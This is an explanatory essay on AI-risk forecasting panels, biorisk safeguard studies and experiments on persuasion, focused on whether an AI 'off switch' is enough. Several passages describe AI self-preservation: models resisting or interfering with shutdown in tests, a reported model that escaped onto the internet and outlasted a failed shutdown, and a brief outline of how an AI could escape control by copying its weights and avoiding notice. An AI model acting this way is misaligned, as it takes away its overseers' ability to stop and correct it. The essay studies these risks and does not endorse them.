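Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Most of the experts are not AI engineers. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

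In the panel's first three waves, different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between two kinds of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Machine-learning skill therefore seems to make little difference to what experts expect. Members of the public differed more clearly from experts, predicting less progress in 71% of comparisons.

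Experts also often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

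The table gives some answers from two waves in the spring of 2026. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the third from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
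| Median year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public was less hopeful about AI than the other two groups but thought a serious accident or attack much less likely. Again, general worry did not reliably predict how much danger people expected. The public also expected slower progress, and less capable systems would presumably have fewer chances to cause such serious harm.

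Forecasters answering the third question mostly had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. The question is not about losing control of AI, so someone could answer 70% and still trust an off switch, which would do little about an error that has already blacked out a city.

The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2050, and a 5% chance by 2100. The estimate for 2100 depended heavily on how capable AI becomes by 2030. It was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. Expecting governments to respond to these warnings is a form of confidence in a fix, but the panel did not ask for a separate probability that they would.

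The latest wave, from June and July 2026, was about benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts therefore associated rapid progress with both more danger and longer lives. A general feeling for or against AI, which seemed to influence answers in Brauner and colleagues' survey, would not produce that combination.

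The panel's first report misdescribed one of its results. It said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, but the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two can be very different.

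Suppose that an expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is not. If *p* is the expert's own probability of rapid progress, the share they should expect is

0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

An answer of 23% would then mean that *p* is only about 4%. Some people probably answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so nobody can tell what the 23% means.

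The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the report. The institute had asked about the panel's verdict because it wanted a question it could score, and people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid. That is a fair reason, but it is hard to write a question that both reveals what people believe and has a clear answer later. A question about whether AI is "under control" would have the same problem.

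### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The closest thing to a forecast of an AI safety fix is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025. The study is about whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help someone cause an epidemic. Forty-six biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how much specific AI abilities and safeguards would change that risk.

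There were two main safeguards. AI developers would keep their models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The law would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The last column of the table shows what each annual risk would add up to over ten years.

| Situation | Median expert's annual risk | Over ten years |
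|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| LLMs reach several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same abilities, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts expected the safeguards to remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of added risk. So people with plenty of technical knowledge can be highly confident in a safety measure when they know what it is and what it has to prevent.

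However, the forecasters were judging a pair of safeguards rather than a simple fix. The two work at different points, so a person who tricks a model into helping still has to get hold of the DNA. The forecasters were also asked to assume that developers and governments would adopt the safeguards, which is like assuming that somebody is willing to press an off switch. The threat they considered was a person misusing a model, whereas an off switch may have to stop a model that is working against the switch.

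The same forecasters were badly wrong about timing. Most expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts on the safeguards, though it doesn't mean that those forecasts were wrong.

Researchers have since checked some related forecasts against an experiment. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. To test whether LLMs would help, it let some participants use only the internet and others use LLMs as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

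Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the LLM group succeeded. The median superforecaster had predicted 8% and 16%, and the median virologist 30% and 40%. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The comparison is shaky because it included only 17 virologists, but it is a useful contrast with the AI benchmarks, where the specialists did better. The superforecasters expected the least change in both cases, and their predictions were better here because little changed.

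Forecasters' accuracy about the experiment again had little relation to their estimates of the larger danger. All 77 had estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was 0.3%. Among the 15 most accurate, the median was 0.18%, a small difference given that estimates ranged from almost zero to more than 1%.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together, unlike those in the tournament. Parry and colleagues had shown them each other's forecasts as well as the result, so it isn't clear which had more effect. But people may find it easier to agree on a measured result than on an argument about the year 2100.

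### Asking whether a safeguard will hold

A direct test of confidence in an off switch would use questions of this checkable kind. Each would name a safeguard and a deadline, and say exactly what would count as failure. For example:

- If OpenAI holds ten unannounced drills of Control Room in 2027, will it stop all model output within 35 seconds every time?
- Before the end of 2027, will an AI company report that a model kept running for more than an hour after someone ordered it to stop?
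- Before the end of 2027, will METR or a similar group publish a test in which a model disables a shutdown system that it was told to leave alone?

The first question is about the machinery, the second also depends on how people behave, and the third is about whether a system would interfere with its switch. Someone might be right to be confident about one and wrong about another, and asking only whether we can "always just turn it off" would not show the difference.

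Drills are particularly useful because they can be run many times. Suppose Anna gives a switch a 98% chance of working each time and Ben gives it 90%. If 20 independent drills all succeed, Anna's estimate implied a 67% chance of that result and Ben's only 12%, so the evidence favours Anna's estimate by more than five to one. As with the space shuttle, though, 20 successes would provide little evidence about rare failures.

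Forecasts are harder to score reliably when the results depend on companies reporting real failures. If no report appears, the switch may have worked, or the company may have kept quiet. A forecaster who distrusts companies and correctly predicts a failure could then lose points because the company didn't report it. Outside evaluators with access to the records would make the answers more reliable.

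Researchers could also ask how much a switch would reduce a particular risk, as the biology study did for its safeguards. Such questions are hard to score because if a company installs the switch, nobody sees what would have happened without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these "if" questions among the unsolved problems for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. AI models could answer thousands of questions about safeguards cheaply, but their forecasts of catastrophe, like people's, differ. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in September 2026, four leading models put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 at between 1.5% and 7.5%.

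People who accurately predict how switches will work on the models of 2027 might be no better than others at judging a switch for a system far more capable than any human. Similarly, good short-run forecasters in the tournament did not agree about extinction. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the questions for each new generation of models and seeing whether the same people stay accurate. To learn whether technical knowledge helped, they would also have to quiz the forecasters on machine learning and on safety research at the start.

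## Experiments on explaining risk, and what communicators should do

The sceptics and worriers who argued about AI for eight weeks came to understand each other well but still disagreed. The deficit model would not predict this. It predicts that people who trust off switches too much are missing some fact and will trust them less once they learn it. People who think the danger is exaggerated can use the same model to argue that the worriers are missing a fact.

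In 1985 the Royal Society in London urged scientists to explain their work to the public, and many hoped that better understanding would increase support for science. Researchers came to doubt that it would, partly because surveys found only a weak link between knowledge and favourable attitudes, and partly because the Americans who know the most about science are the most divided over climate change.

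Studies of particular disputes gave another reason. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England, and the government restricted sheep sales. Officials expected the restrictions to last a few weeks, but some stayed in force until 2012. Government scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay, but the hills are peaty, so plants and sheep kept absorbing it. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers distrusted the scientists largely because of mistakes like this one and because the scientists ignored what farmers knew about their own land, problems that lessons in physics would not have fixed.

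It doesn't follow that information never changes minds. Experiments suggest that some ways of giving it work much better than others.

### Asking people how something works

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested people's understanding of everyday objects in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, including zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in experts as well as novices, so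 a machine-learning engineer may have it too.

This finding has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen's *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, found that people rate their understanding of a device lower when they are shown its parts, even if they don't have to write an explanation. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, showing half the students whole devices and the other half the parts. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 in the first group and 4.22 in the second. They think people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. This mistake is easy to make about an off switch, because everybody knows how to press one.

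The drop in confidence may not come from discovering a particular gap, though. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding something unrelated. Someone who has just failed to explain how a zip works may feel less sure about off switches without having learned anything about them.

Feeling less knowledgeable also doesn't necessarily change a person's opinion. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), people who explained in detail how political policies would work then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. This did not happen when participants listed reasons for their views instead. But FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications,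 lists two later attempts that both failed. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tested just over 1,000 people, who again felt they understood less after explaining a policy but did not become clearly more moderate. The second was *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024).

Asking people how an off switch would work will probably make them less sure that they understand it, but may not make them trust it less.

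### Teaching a mechanism

Communicators can teach people how something works if they can't explain it themselves. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) found that almost no Americans knew the basic mechanism of global warming: sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of it on its way out. Between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching produced a lasting improvement in understanding and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that global warming is happening.

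In another of their seven experiments, a list of seven relevant statistics had a similar effect on acceptance. But in the last experiment, misleading statistics made people less accepting and much less confident in their own knowledge, so the technique also works for people who want to mislead.

In *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (2020), Rotman, Weber and Perkins found that explaining the mechanism of global warming changed beliefs more than describing its consequences, but that the effect depended on people's politics. Taube and colleagues (2023) point out that such explanations would have limited value if they worked mainly on environmentalists.

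Some facts about off switches are as easy to teach as the greenhouse effect. For example, a company can't shut down a copy of a model that is running on a stranger's computer. But specialists dispute the claim that an advanced system would interfere with its off switch. A teacher can explain the reasoning behind that claim, as in the example of the delivery system, and should present it as an argument. Students may understand the argument and still reject it, as some of the AI specialists did after Field's readings, which had no clear effect overall.

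### Telling people what experts think

Communicators who don't want to explain a mechanism often report that experts agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested this on 10,527 people, who beforehand underestimated the agreement by 12 percentage points on average. Some of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimates of the agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Their own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to between about the 52nd and 54th, and their support for public action did not directly increase.

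So the message mostly changed what people thought experts believed. Off switches are a further problem because AI specialists disagree about them. To be honest, a communicator would have to report that about a third of the specialists in one small survey agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Quoting only the safety researchers would falsely suggest that specialists agree.

Messages about expert agreement can also make people more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments, neither about risk, in which these messages indirectly increased support for AI research, partly by making people more hopeful.

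### Answering a person's own argument

Some of the largest changes in belief come from conversations in which an AI model responds to a person's own reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, and rated it again. To find out what made the conversations work, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a study of 1,290 people. The table gives the main results.

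| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the original. In a second study of 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and 11.8 after a single personalized message, compared with 1.4 after an unrelated conversation. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the drop in belief was still there two months later.

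The first study could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be real. This matters for whether communicators should announce their aims. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning beforehand gave people some protection. That is compatible with the slightly smaller fall among people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points, compared with 10.9).

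Costello and colleagues also did not compare these conversations with a good ready-made message, so they did not show that tailoring is necessary. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that, on political issues, an AI model that tailored its messages or interacted with people was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories, because believers give many different reasons, while people who say "just unplug it" make nearly the same argument each time.

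The bigger obstacle to applying this research is a gap in the evidence. Many conspiracy theories are plainly false, so an AI model can find strong evidence against them. There is strong evidence about some ways an off switch can fail, but none about how one would work on a system far more capable than people.

Conversation can change opinions even when there is no agreed answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation,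 which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the argument, and those who did usually got only a few sentences. A passing comment about off switches would probably have just as little effect. In ordinary life, people seldom have a whole conversation on a subject a researcher has chosen, so experiments that pay them to do so exaggerate what communicators can achieve.

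The open conversation also worked in both directions, moving people who had supported basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22. Communicators therefore shouldn't treat changing someone's mind about off switches as evidence of being right.

It may be easier to make people less certain than more certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign that they could raise it. That would help a communicator who wants to reduce unjustified certainty on either side.

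### Messages about AI risk

A few researchers have tested arguments about AI risk directly, with less impressive results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a severe loss of power. They then read one of ten arguments for this risk, or a comparison text about AI and music, and estimated the chance again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

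In an early round that paired the arguments with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In the main round, the argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%. A reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the experts' figure.

A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had more effect. It consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares on the danger of extinction, a 35-minute discussion that included counterarguments, and questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The table shows how people's estimates of the danger changed, grouped by how much they said they had already heard about it.

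| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These results fit the idea that arguments have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt they should give higher answers after the talk. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also helped assess the effect of his own talk.

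After about an hour, the people with little familiarity also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as greater clarity. It could equally be the start of overconfidence, and a quiz would be needed to tell which.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines and found that those about AI catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms that AI is already causing. This is evidence against what critics of extinction warnings sometimes say, which is that the warnings distract people from present harms.

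Campaigners, by contrast, want to know what will get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. The consultancy Engagious, in its focus group report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems and working up to future catastrophe. This may be good advice for a campaign, but a message can make people more worried without helping them judge whether an off switch would work.

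### Whether a fix makes people drop other precautions

If people hear that companies have a good off switch, they may stop supporting other safety measures. Studies of a similar concern about geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet or removing carbon dioxide from the air) have had conflicting results. In 2016, Christine Merk and others reported that Germans who had learned about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere bought more carbon offsets than people who had not. In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and others found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide saw climate change as less of a threat, which was linked to less support for cutting emissions.

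Reassurance about AI can affect people's views on policy too. In an experiment with 2,142 people, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulating AI (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public considered an imaginary project to build an AI model that they believed had experiences. Their support depended strongly on whether the description mentioned safeguards or a lack of them.

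Neither study was about shutdown. For a direct test, researchers could randomly assign some participants to read an accurate description of OpenAI's Control Room, then ask everyone how much they support outside testing and limits on training. A third group could read the same description plus a sentence on what the system can't do, to see whether that prevents any loss of support.

### The advice, graded

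None of these experiments measured belief in an off switch, so the evidence for the advice below is moderate at best. "Moderate" means that randomized experiments on other subjects support the advice, and "weak" means that the evidence is indirect or mixed.

| Advice | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the person's own argument with specific facts | Moderate | Without evidence and reasoning, conversations about conspiracy theories lost about two-thirds of their effect |
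| Ask "how would it work?" before contradicting | Moderate for making people feel less sure they understand, weak for changing opinions | The illusion of explanatory depth is well established, but the effect on political opinions failed to replicate |
| Explain which condition of the fix may fail | Moderate for plain facts, weak for disputed arguments | Lessons on global warming worked, but taught settled science |
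| Don't treat disagreement as ignorance | Weak | Informed specialists and forecasters disagree, but nobody has tested whether acknowledging this persuades people |
| Grant what the fix does achieve | Untested | It is accurate, but might make people drop other precautions |
| State uncertainty | Untested | Adding counterarguments reversed the effect in a small poll, which is a related but different matter |

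The last two pieces of advice may make a message less persuasive, but they are still worth following if the aim is to help people reach a justified level of confidence. A listener who becomes less worried after hearing both sides may have understood them correctly.

The advice on disagreement also affects which beliefs a communicator tries to correct. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote two papers in 2018 on doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. The first, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, argues that companies could promote such doubts to avoid regulation, although most doubters so far seemed honest. The second, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, is about solutions. Baum explains in the institute's *October Newsletter* that it concentrates on stopping false claims from spreading, because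 psychologists have found them difficult to correct afterwards. Costello and colleagues' results are a reason to be more hopeful about correction.

A communicator has to establish that a claim is false before calling it misinformation. The claim "OpenAI can stop every copy of every AI model" is false. But "An off switch will be enough for the AI systems of 2035" is a prediction that some well-informed specialists would agree with, so calling it misinformation would be inaccurate and insulting.

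### Two replies to "just unplug it"

A reply for someone with no technical background might read:

> Being able to unplug an AI is useful, but it may not be enough. If the AI runs in one company's building, cutting it off will probably work, and companies should be able to do that. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the switch has to work. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed, and a model that had got onto the internet ran for another two and a half hours. If people have copied the AI onto other computers, those copies will keep running. Some experts think a very capable AI might try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish its task once it is off, though others doubt that.

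In conversation, the speaker should stop after the first question and listen. The person may be picturing a server room, in which case the two might not disagree. If the person can't describe the steps, Rozenblit and Keil's findings suggest that trying to will make them less sure they understand.

The reply includes the September failure because specific evidence accounted for most of the effect in Costello and colleagues' conversations. The sentence on copies explains a mechanism that nobody disputes, while the one on resistance to shutdown briefly gives the reason, along with the fact that experts disagree. The reply doesn't mention how many experts are worried, because there is no consensus to report and the argument from expert opinion did badly in AI Impacts' poll. The reply begins and ends with concessions because they are true, though no experiment supports including them.

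For a machine-learning engineer, the reply could be:

> Which system do you have in mind? If the weights stay on your own servers, revoking a job's permission to run is a good control. OpenAI's Control Room does this within 35 seconds, not counting the time it takes to detect a problem, but it can't stop copies of the weights running elsewhere. An agent trained to finish tasks could also have a reason to avoid shutdown, unless its training counteracts that. Models have interfered with shutdown in some controlled tests, though nobody knows how often they would in ordinary use. What chance would you give each of these failures: the problem goes undetected, a copy can't be reached, or the model interferes with shutdown? What test result would change your estimates?

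The engineer already knows what weights are and how to stop a job, so explaining either would waste time and might seem condescending. The reply focuses on detection and on the model's incentives, which an engineer may have had less reason to think about. Asking for separate estimates draws attention to the parts, as Zemla and Corral's pictures of dismantled devices do. It may also reveal a good argument that the communicator hasn't considered.

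The final question comes from the forecasters' search for evidence that would change their minds. That search did little to bring their views closer, so one should expect at most a clearer disagreement. Experts at the Harvard event did not become more worried either, though there were only ten of them.

Both replies are shorter than most of the messages in these experiments. Even in Costello and colleagues' brief version, the AI model gave three replies of nearly 200 words each. A single reply as short as either of the two here would probably have a smaller effect.

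### Is this advocacy?

A critic could say that all this advice is a way of making people more afraid of AI. Soares was promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilize the public. Anyone who tries to correct overconfidence in off switches has already decided which side is overconfident, though specialists disagree.

One reply is that the methods don't depend on wanting to persuade, since Costello and colleagues' AI model was just as effective when instructed only to inform. But this doesn't fully answer the critic, because someone can mislead people with accurate facts by choosing only the alarming ones.

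Communicators should also use these methods to correct exaggerated fear. If someone is certain that an advanced AI will escape and that nobody will be able to stop it, a communicator can ask how it would escape. The AI would have to get past the limits on its network access, copy its weights, find enough suitable chips to run on, and avoid notice throughout. If each step had a 50% chance of success, given success at the earlier ones, the whole plan would have about a 6% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06). The communicator should also mention that a system might get many attempts.

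To test whether communicators are even-handed, researchers could recruit people who are sure the switch will work and people who are sure it will fail. They could then judge each message by whether both groups answer factual questions better and make more accurate forecasts about shutdown drills, rather than by how many people adopt the communicator's opinion.
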